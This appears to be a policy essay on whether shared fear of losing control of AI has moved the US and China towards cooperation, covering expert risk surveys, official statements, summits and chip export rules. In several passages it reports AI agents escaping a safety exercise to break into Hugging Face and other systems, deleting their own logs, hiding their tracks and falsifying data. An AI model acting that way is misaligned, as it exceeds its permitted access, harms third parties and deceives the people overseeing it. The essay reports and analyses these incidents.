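The faster pace of AI could make cooperation either easier or harder than it has been on climate change. Most of the harm from today's emissions will come after the politicians who could prevent it have left office. A leader who expects to lose control of an AI system within a few years should have a stronger, more personal motive for restraint. But slow warming gave governments time to fail at Kyoto, try again in Paris 18 years later, and wait for solar panels to become cheap. If Amodei is right that the danger from AI could be months away, they would have to succeed at the first attempt. The loss of time probably matters more than the stronger motive, unless a smaller accident frightens governments early.

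AI has fewer important actors than climate change, which makes an agreement easier to negotiate. The United States and China could make a deal without the consent of nearly 200 governments. Free-riding is also a smaller problem when each of two countries knows that its own conduct largely determines the danger. But concern about relative gains is strongest when there are only two rivals, as Snidal found. A partial agreement would also achieve less for AI than for climate change. Emissions add up, so 80 willing countries can slow warming even if the rest do nothing, whereas one careless AI developer could cause a disaster even if everyone else is careful.

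The distribution of the damage gives states more reason to cooperate on AI than on climate change. Low-lying countries such as the Marshall Islands have caused almost none of the warming and may lose their land, while some of the largest emitters expect to cope. The largest AI failures would also harm the country that built the system. In this respect AI is closer to ozone depletion, where the United States expected enormous benefits for its own citizens from protecting the ozone layer.

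Scientific uncertainty is a reason to expect less cooperation on AI than on climate change. Governments have approved reports stating that people have unequivocally warmed the planet, and they still haven't cut emissions nearly enough. They have no comparable agreement about loss of control of AI, so the climate record may be too hopeful a guide. Ozone is a partial exception, because governments acted before the science was settled. But those precautions were cheap, and the less certain a danger is, the cheaper the precautions must be for governments to take them.

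How much states would give up by restraining AI depends on which part of its development is dangerous. Refrigerators can work without CFCs and homes can run on solar power instead of coal, but a more capable AI system has no obvious substitute. If the danger grows with general capability, AI is a harder case than climate change, because restraint would mean giving up the very thing states are competing for. If the danger comes mainly from a few practices, such as letting AI systems design their successors without human checks, governments might ban those and keep most of the benefits. Astral Codex Ten's estimate that ordinary safety rules would cost the United States 1 or 2 per cent suggests that AI resembles the ozone case, whereas Aschenbrenner's six-month halt would be closer to Kyoto.

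The trade measures in the Montreal Protocol resemble Brundage's proposal to deny AI chips to states that break the rules. Denying chips is most effective while China cannot make equally good ones itself, and doing so gives China more reason to learn how.

Rivalry could also help, as it did with solar panels, if customers and armies preferred AI systems that reliably followed instructions. But safety methods can also make AI more powerful and so potentially more dangerous, whereas better solar panels do not increase the harm from coal.

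Domestic climate politics suggests that limits become harder to adopt the longer states wait. DuPont could give up CFCs because they were a small part of its business, but oil companies depended on oil, and their wealth helped them to resist limits. If Colgan and colleagues are right that political power grows with the value of what people own, each new data centre will strengthen opposition to limits on AI by adding investors, workers and towns that would lose from them. Those groups could also argue, as American opponents of Kyoto did, that China would not stop.

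## What experts and governments say they believe about loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report*, written by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts, is the closest equivalent in AI to the climate reports that governments approve. The February 2026 edition describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Its contributors judged that current systems could not yet cause this but were improving in relevant abilities, such as working without supervision. They reported that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some consider it implausible, some likely, and others improbable but harmful enough to prepare for.

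### How far the experts disagree

Three studies measured this disagreement. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The survey had three versions of a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Ezra Karger and colleagues ran a tournament for *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) in which AI specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) debated their estimates for months. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

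| Study | Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace, 2023 survey | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 5% |
| Grace, 2023 survey | 661 AI researchers | The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 10% |
| Grace, 2023 survey | 655 AI researchers | The same as the first, within 100 years | 5% |
| Karger, 2022 tournament | AI specialists | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
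| Karger, 2022 tournament | Superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Rosenberg | Worried participants | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Rosenberg | Sceptical participants | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |

Answers to Grace's survey varied widely around the medians. Depending on the version of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more. The estimates also depend on the wording. The median for extinction through inability to control AI was twice the median for extinction from AI in general, even though the first is one form of the second and so cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the difference shows that the estimates are not firm. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers contacted took part, and all three studies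 predate the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents.

Rosenberg's participants discussed the question for eight weeks, but neither group moved far towards the other. They looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was an independent evaluator concluding that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected even that to close only a small part of the gap between the groups.

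An official could therefore find a reputable estimate to support either racing or restraint. In the worked example from the formal models, a state with k at 1 holds back if a lone race carries a risk above 3 per cent and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 for each side. The median AI researcher's estimate is above that limit, and the median superforecaster's is far below it. If the loss would be only 100, the limit rises to 23 per cent, and a state would race even if it accepted the typical estimate from Rosenberg's worried group. The comparison is rough because the estimates cover all future AI, whereas an official needs to know how much risk one project adds.

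Sceptics also give reasons for their low estimates. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that people who expect AI to take over are projecting human behaviour onto machines. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can control AI in many ways besides giving it the right aims, including audits, monitoring and limits on access. They also expect a system that carries out its instructions in destructive ways to fail at small tasks long before anyone trusts it with large ones.

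Both sides can cite the July attack. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* reports that OpenAI's agents edited and deleted their activity logs, and that the company did not know they had escaped until Hugging Face, which they had attacked, alerted it. This counts against the hope that developers will notice failures quickly. But the failure came to light during a test, before the agents had done anything close to a catastrophe, which is roughly the early warning that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

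People who build AI also disagree. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, wrote in a November 2026 essay that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are (VOA). LeCun, who used to hold a senior AI post at Meta, thinks such fears are misplaced.

### Xi Jinping and "controllable" AI

At the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, Chinese leader Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control at all times and for prompt improvements in measures against loss of control, according to Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026). He wanted laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency responses. He compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

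What Xi meant by loss of control is less clear. Xinhua, the state news agency, explained that keeping AI controllable did not mean shackling it, and gave biased algorithms, information bubbles and the misuse of data as examples of harm. The Chinese word for "controllable", *kekong*, also appears in the official phrase for technology that China can make without foreign suppliers. An American official may take "controllable" AI to mean a system that obeys its operators, while a Chinese official may also think of chips that Washington cannot withhold.

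China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024, lists the risk that AI could acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to take control from people. A 2025 revision made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. These documents show that Chinese officials recognise the danger in roughly the same sense as Bengio and his colleagues, though the documents list it among many other risks and do not estimate its likelihood.

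Chinese officials and party writers became more explicit after the July attack. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Will Take the Blame for a Possible Loss of Control of AI?", 2026), published on the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, compared the agents to a student who breaks out of an exam to search the teacher's office for the answers. It cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of complete loss of control, as well as LeCun's doubts, and concluded that more and more people see the risk as real. But it blamed American policy for paying too little attention to safety.

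Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, listed five dangers from AI at a press conference on 1 September. She said that models at several large technology companies had broken out of closed test environments and attacked real systems, and that the extreme risk of loss of control required great vigilance. Her fifth danger was "technological hegemony", and she accused certain countries of restricting exports and publishing false test reports to smear other countries' models. American test results, such as those for DeepSeek's model, are therefore unlikely to persuade Beijing that Chinese laboratories are careless.

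### What Chen Yixin wrote

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published the most discussed Chinese statement on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, the regulator's magazine. The opening, which Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) reproduces, calls AI the main battleground of global technological competition and a new arena for rivalry between great powers. Chen then described six risks, which Gelonghui's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) gives in Chinese:

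1. Hostile forces could use fake videos, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and threaten China's political system.
2. Models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber make it much easier to find software flaws and attack important infrastructure.
3. Foreign spies can use AI to collect secrets, and Chinese users leak data by entering it into foreign AI products.
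4. Countries with a lead in AI use export restrictions, control of standards and closed products to hold others back.
5. Opaque algorithms, corrupted data and automated decisions could worsen bias, make it unclear who is responsible and outpace the law.
6. AI is changing warfare, as the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran showed, and better algorithms bring an advantage on the battlefield.

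None of these is loss of control. The fifth comes closest, but it concerns faulty or unaccountable decisions. In the third, Chen mentions that outsiders could remotely take over the device permissions of popular open-source AI agents, but in that case a human gains control. The New Indian Express reports that he did not mention existential risk or slowing down.

His remedies also focus on China's own strength. According to UDN's *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」*, Chen put the party's leadership first, followed by coordination between departments and better monitoring of risks. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* adds that he wanted more research on chips and other core technologies. International cooperation came last on his list. Chen treated AI security mainly as something China could provide for itself. That is at odds with the premise that no state can remove the danger alone, which is step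 3 of the argument that shared danger overrides competition.

The Los Angeles Times presented the article as a warning that runaway AI capabilities could threaten the Communist Party's rule. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) instead described a warning about foreign threats, political control and rivalry, and found no sign that Chen had timed it to match American calls for a slowdown. The Chinese text supports Bloomberg's description. The Los Angeles Times may have used "runaway" loosely to mean fast-growing, but readers who took it to mean AI escaping human control would attribute to Chen a fear he did not express.

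Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, read the article as a sign that Beijing would approach the coming AI talks as an adversary and would not trade political security or control of its data for a safety agreement, according to World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*. Gao's reading fits the text better than the Los Angeles Times' does. But Chen runs the ministry responsible for catching foreign spies, so he would be expected to write about them. His silence on loss of control is stronger evidence of his ministry's priorities than of Xi's beliefs.

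The earlier official position remained in place after Chen's article. On 1 December 2026, *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* in People's Daily still quoted Xi's call to be more aware of risks and keep AI safe and controllable.

### What American officials say

In September 2026 President Trump called the growing concern about AI a "hoax" and wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In his view, the only protection needed was a strong and smart president. He was a little more cautious at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, where he described AI as "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", and said that "we have to be careful" (VOA). But he also rejected any "globalist regulation" there.

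Other officials have taken the danger more seriously without calling for restraint. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose title begins "Winning the Race", proposed research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work. Its main reason was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. In an interview two months earlier, Vice President JD Vance had described a trust dilemma without dismissing the danger. He said he did not know whether the United States should ever pause AI development, because China might not pause too.

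Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told CNBC in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The understanding also concerns a different danger from loss of control. An AI system could escape from a civilian laboratory even if a general approved every missile launch.

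Members of Congress from both parties have called for legislation on advanced AI. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027. In 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory federal testing of advanced systems for dangers including loss of control. But none of these legislators can commit the United States to restraint, and the president can ignore them when he negotiates with Beijing.

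The Los Angeles Times reports that new AI models had alarmed some Trump administration officials, and that the administration reversed course over the summer to support a loose federal framework for releasing the most advanced systems. Trump's team still disagreed about whether to negotiate with China at all, and senior officials doubted that anyone could verify or enforce an agreement. Officials can therefore accept the danger and still oppose cooperation.

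American companies give officials another reason to race. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, said in September that "you cannot do safety from second place". An official who agrees with her can take loss of control very seriously and still prefer safe racing.

### Whether either side knows what the other fears

Three questions test whether fear of losing control is common knowledge between Washington and Beijing, starting with whether each side believes in the danger.

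China's official position is that loss of control is a real risk, though one of many, and it is uncertain how much weight the leadership gives it. Some American officials and legislators believe the risk is real, but the president publicly calls the alarm a hoax. Any agreement would need his approval, so Washington is at best divided on the question.

An American official told the Los Angeles Times that Chen's article accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government about the growing risks. The article was not about loss of control, so it is poor evidence that Xi's government worries about that risk. The official may have had better evidence from intelligence, or may have meant the risks that Chen described. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, is more specific. He cites Xi's July speech and says that Beijing is closely watching runaway AI incidents in America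 and seems more willing to discuss an agreement as China falls behind.

Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, accepts that the Communist Party would dislike an uncontrollable AI that undermined its rule. But he thinks it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing sees this as a problem to negotiate over, especially while it feels disadvantaged. Chen's list of remedies supports his view.

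Chinese officials have their own reasons to doubt American warnings about AI. When an AI researcher's warning started a debate about safety in the United States in September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The loudest American warnings often come from people who also want tighter chip controls, such as Amodei, so Chinese officials can easily take the warnings for arguments against China. They also hear Trump deny that there is much to fear.

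In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that AI could cause serious harm through unintended problems of control. This is the best example of either government expressing its fear in a way the other must notice. Both publicly signed the same text, much as Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed the same sentence about nuclear war in 1985. But Biden was president in 2023, and Trump's "hoax" remark has since made the American signature a poor guide to what Washington believes.

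Two governments that fear loss of control, each fairly confident that the other does too, may still race without a new public statement. In the trust dilemma from the formal models, Washington should hold back only if it is at least 83 per cent sure that Beijing will too. Suppose Beijing will hold back only if it fears loss of control and also thinks that Washington does. If Washington is 90 per cent sure of the first condition and, given that, 90 per cent sure of the second, it is 81 per cent sure of both, so it should race. If Beijing's restraint also depended on a third condition that Washington was 90 per cent sure of, Washington's confidence would fall to about 73 per cent. A joint declaration by the two leaders could settle all these doubts at once, provided each leader believed that the other meant it.

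### Why public statements may be strategic

A government has reasons to exaggerate or conceal its fear of losing control of AI. A country that is behind gains if the leader slows down, so it gives up little by calling for caution. Chinese diplomats argue that the United States is driving the most dangerous advances in AI, while American officials report that Chinese-linked groups are trying to steal or copy the best American models. Beijing may sincerely fear loss of control, and expressing that fear may also help it catch up. Washington could therefore discount Chinese warnings even if they were sincere.

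Denying the risk can also be useful. Trump blamed China for encouraging American opposition to data centres, and admitting that AI might escape control would help that opposition. Green's point about the advantage of seeming unworried also applies, so Trump's "hoax" remark could reflect his real opinion or be aimed at voters, investors or Beijing.

The audience for a statement gives some indication of its sincerity. Xi spoke about human control at an international conference, where he was also promoting China as a leader in AI governance. The governance framework and Wang Lihong's press conference were aimed mainly at Chinese companies and officials, who have to act on what they are told, so they are better evidence that Beijing takes the danger seriously. But Washington is less likely to notice statements made for a domestic audience, and may misread those it does notice. Chen's article,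 published in a Chinese regulator's magazine, reached American officials within days, along with at least one misleading account of its contents.

Shared terms would reduce this kind of misunderstanding. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank under Chen's ministry, has proposed that the two countries develop a common vocabulary for AI risks. Scholars have already begun this work. According to Tsinghua University's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), the university and Brookings have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security since October 2019, and each has published three reports on AI terms. Such work helps officials understand one another, but it cannot show them whether the other side is sincere.

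In *Beyond the AI Race*, an essay from the same university, Xiao recommends more of this work, along with ways to communicate about incidents whose cause is unclear. She warns that when trust is low, one side may mistake the other's technical failure for a deliberate act. Chen's framing makes this more likely, because Chinese security officials who think of powerful American models mainly as weapons for hostile forces will probably see an escaped model as an attack.

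Statements that harm the speaker's own interests are more convincing. If a government disclosed a serious loss-of-control incident in one of its own laboratories, it would be making such a statement, and its rival would have good reason to believe that it was worried. So far the most prominent disclosures have come from American companies. In September OpenAI reported six more cases of its agents misbehaving, including some in which they hid their tracks or falsified data. The official Chinese warnings cite failures like these but mention no comparable failure in a Chinese laboratory. *Qiushi*'s website used the July attack as proof that American policy was careless, which gives Chinese laboratories and their government little encouragement to report their own failures.

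## US and Chinese conduct on AI risk up to December 2026

Concessions are better evidence of what governments fear than statements are. In the summer of 2026, an American company's AI agents broke into outside computer systems. Trump and Xi met before the break-ins and twice afterwards, which makes a rough test possible. If a shared danger overrides competition, the two governments should have cooperated more after the break-ins than before, and in ways that required them to give something up.

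### Geneva and a sentence about nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first talks devoted to the risks of AI. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser at the time, writes in Mint that the meeting produced no significant results, though the two sides identified areas that needed more work. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their technology.

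In November 2024, Biden and Xi issued a joint statement on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Sullivan says it took more than a year to negotiate, although neither government was known to want a computer to launch its missiles, so neither seemed to be giving anything up. Chinese officials tend to distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar wording in international bodies, so China had to differ publicly with Russia to agree.

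The statement shows that the two governments can agree about AI while competing over it. But it provided for no inspections, and it covered a decision made in war, not an accident in a laboratory. It also didn't soften the competition. Two months later, Biden's government published a rule to control exports of advanced chips to most of the world. Sullivan says he worked hard to keep the American lead.

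### Bessent's offer in May 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists the results of the visit, including an order for 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm sales, and new boards to manage trade and investment, but it does not mention AI.

During the visit, Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are gonna start talking" and that they would work out best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" (Awesome Capital's *Bessent* (2026)). He was thinking about models such as Anthropic's Mythos. The Treasury was already helping the 11 largest American banks fix flaws in their software, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

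Bessent, the American official who did most to arrange the talks, said they were possible because the United States was ahead, and doubted that they would happen if China were leading. He also planned to build American practices and values into the rules and then spread them worldwide. In April he had put the American lead at just three to six months (Miami Herald). In June he said the "biggest risk" for America on AI was China getting ahead (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026).

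Asia Times (2026) reported in July that some Chinese commentators instead thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the race, especially after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries. Each side could present the same meeting as proof of its own strength. This made the talks easier to accept at home, but neither explanation had much to do with a common danger.

The rest of the Beijing summit was similarly ambiguous. Both governments promised "strategic stability", but Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts and found that they meant different things by it. Washington emphasized deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that strategic competition had not changed, and that later meetings would manage tensions without resolving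 the main conflicts.

### Accidents outside the laboratory

In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during what was meant to be a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal (VOA). The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed American government websites over the summer.

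Before these incidents, loss of control was mostly a forecast. They were far from catastrophic, and people regained control each time, but they showed that a state could suffer from its own companies' technology without an enemy's involvement. The Australian breach also showed that an accident in one country's laboratory could reach another government's computers.

The victims of the incidents could see at least some of the damage, which made a reporting agreement for AI, modeled on the Cold War agreement on nuclear accidents, somewhat more realistic.

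But these accidents did not threaten the two rivals equally, because all of the targets were in the United States or an allied country. Beijing had reason to worry that a Chinese hospital or bank might be next, and it also had evidence that American companies were careless. An accident of this size gives a rival reason to ask for warnings, and perhaps some satisfaction, but little reason to stop its own projects.

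### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

By September, American lawmakers and AI executives were urging Trump to negotiate a safety framework with Xi, who was about to visit Washington. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributes AI's place at the top of the agenda to concern about catastrophic risks to humanity. A few days before the summit, Bessent met his Chinese counterpart in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents.

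On the morning of his meeting with Xi, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too (Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026)). Xi told reporters at the White House that AI must always stay under human control. According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'*, it was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that the technology might threaten humanity.

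Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list of results. The seventh item is a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The two governments would hold the next exchange in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The White House called the same arrangement the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House claimed both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list, however, used "AI" throughout.

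According to the Romanian broadcaster's report *SUA și China nu vor colabora pentru dezvoltarea AI*, Trump would go no further because he intended to keep the American lead in AI. He said that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead, and that he and Xi had not spent very long on the subject. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier post, which said that China also wanted to leave AI alone, though either belief gave him a reason not to negotiate.

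Trump's trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that sales of the best American chips had not been part of the talks because these were the "crown jewels" of American technology (ABP Live's *Trump Hails 'Very Productive' Talks With Xi Jinping, Says 'Tremendous Things' Ahead*). Xi, by contrast, said that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", according to the Chinese foreign ministry (Hindustan Times' *Trump hails Xi meet as 'very productive'*). China has an obvious interest in that principle because it is behind in chips.

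### A channel without rules

The US and China have announced a channel, but Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government had said what kind of incident would warrant using it or what they would tell each other. Greer noted that most governments have no AI department, so it is unclear whom to call.

Experts who spoke to VOA expected different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

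The choice of trigger affects which of the 2026 incidents would be covered. Triolo's would cover the attack on Hugging Face and perhaps the agents that probed government websites, but not the Australian breach, because Australia is a third country. Chan's would probably miss all of them. A threshold of serious harm would leave out the smaller, earlier failures that are most useful to report.

Triolo also thought that domestic reporting rules for big AI companies would have to come first, followed by an agreed threshold, and that the channel would need staff with technical knowledge. He thought the channel could be useful even in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

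Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be nearly the most that relations between the two countries allow. He believes the United States is ahead, but that China is close enough to think it can catch up.

### The chip rule of 16 November

On 16 November, two days before Trump landed in China, his government tightened its controls on AI chips. American rules already stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips, but they could still rent computing power from data centres elsewhere, and many did so in south-east Asia. The new rule blocks much of this renting.

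Suppliers now need a US licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). For comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek said it used about 2,000 similar chips to train its V3 model in 2024. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is an American company.

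The Institute for Progress estimates that rented access to AI chips could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

By the institute's figures, each doubling of the American advantage in computing power adds a little over three months to the American lead. If the rule removed the whole quarter, the lead would grow by roughly 1.3 months, and if it removed a third, by nearly two. The real effect is probably smaller, since Chinese companies can still rent below the limit, smuggle chips or use their own. The American government was still willing to anger Beijing just before a summit for an advantage of perhaps a month.

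China's foreign ministry said the rule was economic coercion and departed from what the two countries had agreed, and that Beijing would take "necessary measures" (The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead with the rule.

The rule also had domestic causes. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned days earlier, after reports of an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, and the scandal drew attention to a Singapore company that officials suspected of diverting chips to China. Trump's advisers were also fighting over how tough to be on Beijing. Trump told reporters that one side wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup", and that both views were acceptable.

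These events explain the timing of the new rule better than the policy behind it, because the United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, under presidents of both parties. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Bessent, who negotiated the AI dialogue, heads the Treasury, so he also helped to write the rule that tightened the chip controls.

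### The meeting in Shenzhen

Xi greeted Trump at the airport on 18 November, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power. They met on 19 November, the day the chip rule came into force. According to the Chinese account, they agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" and to cooperate more on AI and drug control. The account also included a call for AI to remain under human control, but did not mention chips (Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*).

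The most specific result was the unwritten understanding on keeping people involved in military decisions made with AI. Describing it to CNBC on 20 November, Bessent referred once to "any military decisions" and at other times only to major actions or operations (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The narrower version would allow a drone to choose its own target in a skirmish.

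If both armed forces kept the broader promise, they would sacrifice more than under any other commitment either government has made on AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than an enemy. Waiting for a person would slow those decisions. But an officer who approves whatever the machine recommends also counts as "involved", and Liao expects commanders to drift towards this under the pressure of war unless someone defines the limits. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was narrower, but both governments put it in writing.

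Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. This is the simplest form of safe racing, in which a state treats its lead as protection against its rival's AI.

Trump told Fox News that the United States might sell China its Blackwell chips, which are currently off limits, in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced. Selling them then would earn money without giving up the US lead.

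### Which agreements led to meetings

By early December, neither government appeared to have reported a session of the AI dialogue or any rules for the incident channel. The Korea Times suggested in September that the promised "exchange" might simply be the next meeting between Trump and Xi. If so, the first session of the dialogue was part of a conversation that *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) says lasted about an hour. Head Topics, which compiled reports from two Singaporean news outlets, describes the governments as having agreed "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other, although in September they had agreed to establish one.

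Other agreements between the two countries moved faster.

| Subject | What the governments agreed | What followed by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | A Board of Trade, in May | The board met by video on 13 November, and its agriculture group met in Beijing later that month |
| Encounters at sea and in the air | Regular talks, in 1998 | Officers met in Hawaii in May and Shanghai in November |
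| Military crises | A memorandum "as soon as possible", in September | A working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November |
| AI | A dialogue and an incident channel, in September | No reported session or rules |

The AI talks are newer than the others, so the comparison is a little unfair. The Board of Trade took six months to hold its first meeting, and the AI dialogue was little more than two months old. The military talks in the table, described in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), rest on long-established contacts. The agriculture group met because both governments had ministries and buyers ready to talk about beef and soybeans (UA.News' *China and US hold first agricultural trade talks*). As far as the public record shows, nobody in either capital yet has the job of answering calls about AI.

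Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could announce rules for the channel. Tariffs may take up most of their time, because the US-China trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

### How far the competition gave way

The two governments are still trying to get ahead of each other. Trump said he intended to keep the American lead, and Beijing is building its own chip industry. Zhu Feng, a scholar of international relations at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but said it would not change America's basic choice to compete (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Pressure in Washington to compete is likely to grow, since Democrats in the new Congress have signalled that they will push for stricter chip controls.

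The United States and China have not agreed to limit AI capabilities either. Amodei and others called for a slower pace in September, and both leaders resisted. The understanding on military decisions restricts how armed forces may use AI but does not limit its capabilities. The only real constraint on capability in this period was the chip rule, which the United States imposed on China.

On paper, the two governments achieved narrow cooperation, with a dialogue, a channel and an unwritten understanding about war. By early December, none of these had produced anything that outsiders could observe. But the cooperation survived a hard test in November 2026, when the chip rule came into force on the day of the summit. China had cancelled risk talks as a penalty before, as it did with maritime talks in 2022. This time it threatened to retaliate over trade but still endorsed cooperation on AI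 risk, and its naval officers met their American counterparts in Shanghai the same week. For now, both governments seem to want to keep the risk talks separate from the competition.

The record is a poor test of the stronger claim, however, because the argument for cooperation assumes that leaders on both sides believe in the danger. Trump had dismissed the alarm as a hoax, so his refusal to limit AI doesn't show what a president who feared it would do. Xi's conduct is more informative, since he has publicly warned about loss of control while China has kept racing. But China is behind, and in a trust dilemma even a worried government will race if it expects its rival to.

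### Other reasons to cooperate

The AI agreements required so little of either government that fear of losing control is only one of several possible explanations. Suppose the two governments had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on a channel if they feared losing control, and a 60 per cent chance if they only wanted something to announce. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should then put the probability of fear at 60 per cent. A limit on capabilities would be much stronger evidence of fear, because a government that only wanted an announcement would be unlikely to accept one.

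Summit politics played a part. Trump and Xi planned four meetings in 2026 and needed results from each. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* describes the September visit as more pomp than substance, and suggests its biggest achievement was the promise to keep talking. By November, Trump's party had lost the midterm elections, and Xi, as host, wanted to show he could manage Washington. This explanation fits both the announcements at the summits and the lack of visible work between them.

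The leaders' need for results explains less well why AI was on the list in September but not in May, since they needed results both times. The incidents and the public alarm that followed came between the two summits. But officials might also have needed the summer to turn Bessent's idea into an agreement, in which case the channel would have appeared even without the incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that American officials announced plans for an incident line before the two leaders met, which suggests that the preparation mattered more than anything the leaders told each other.

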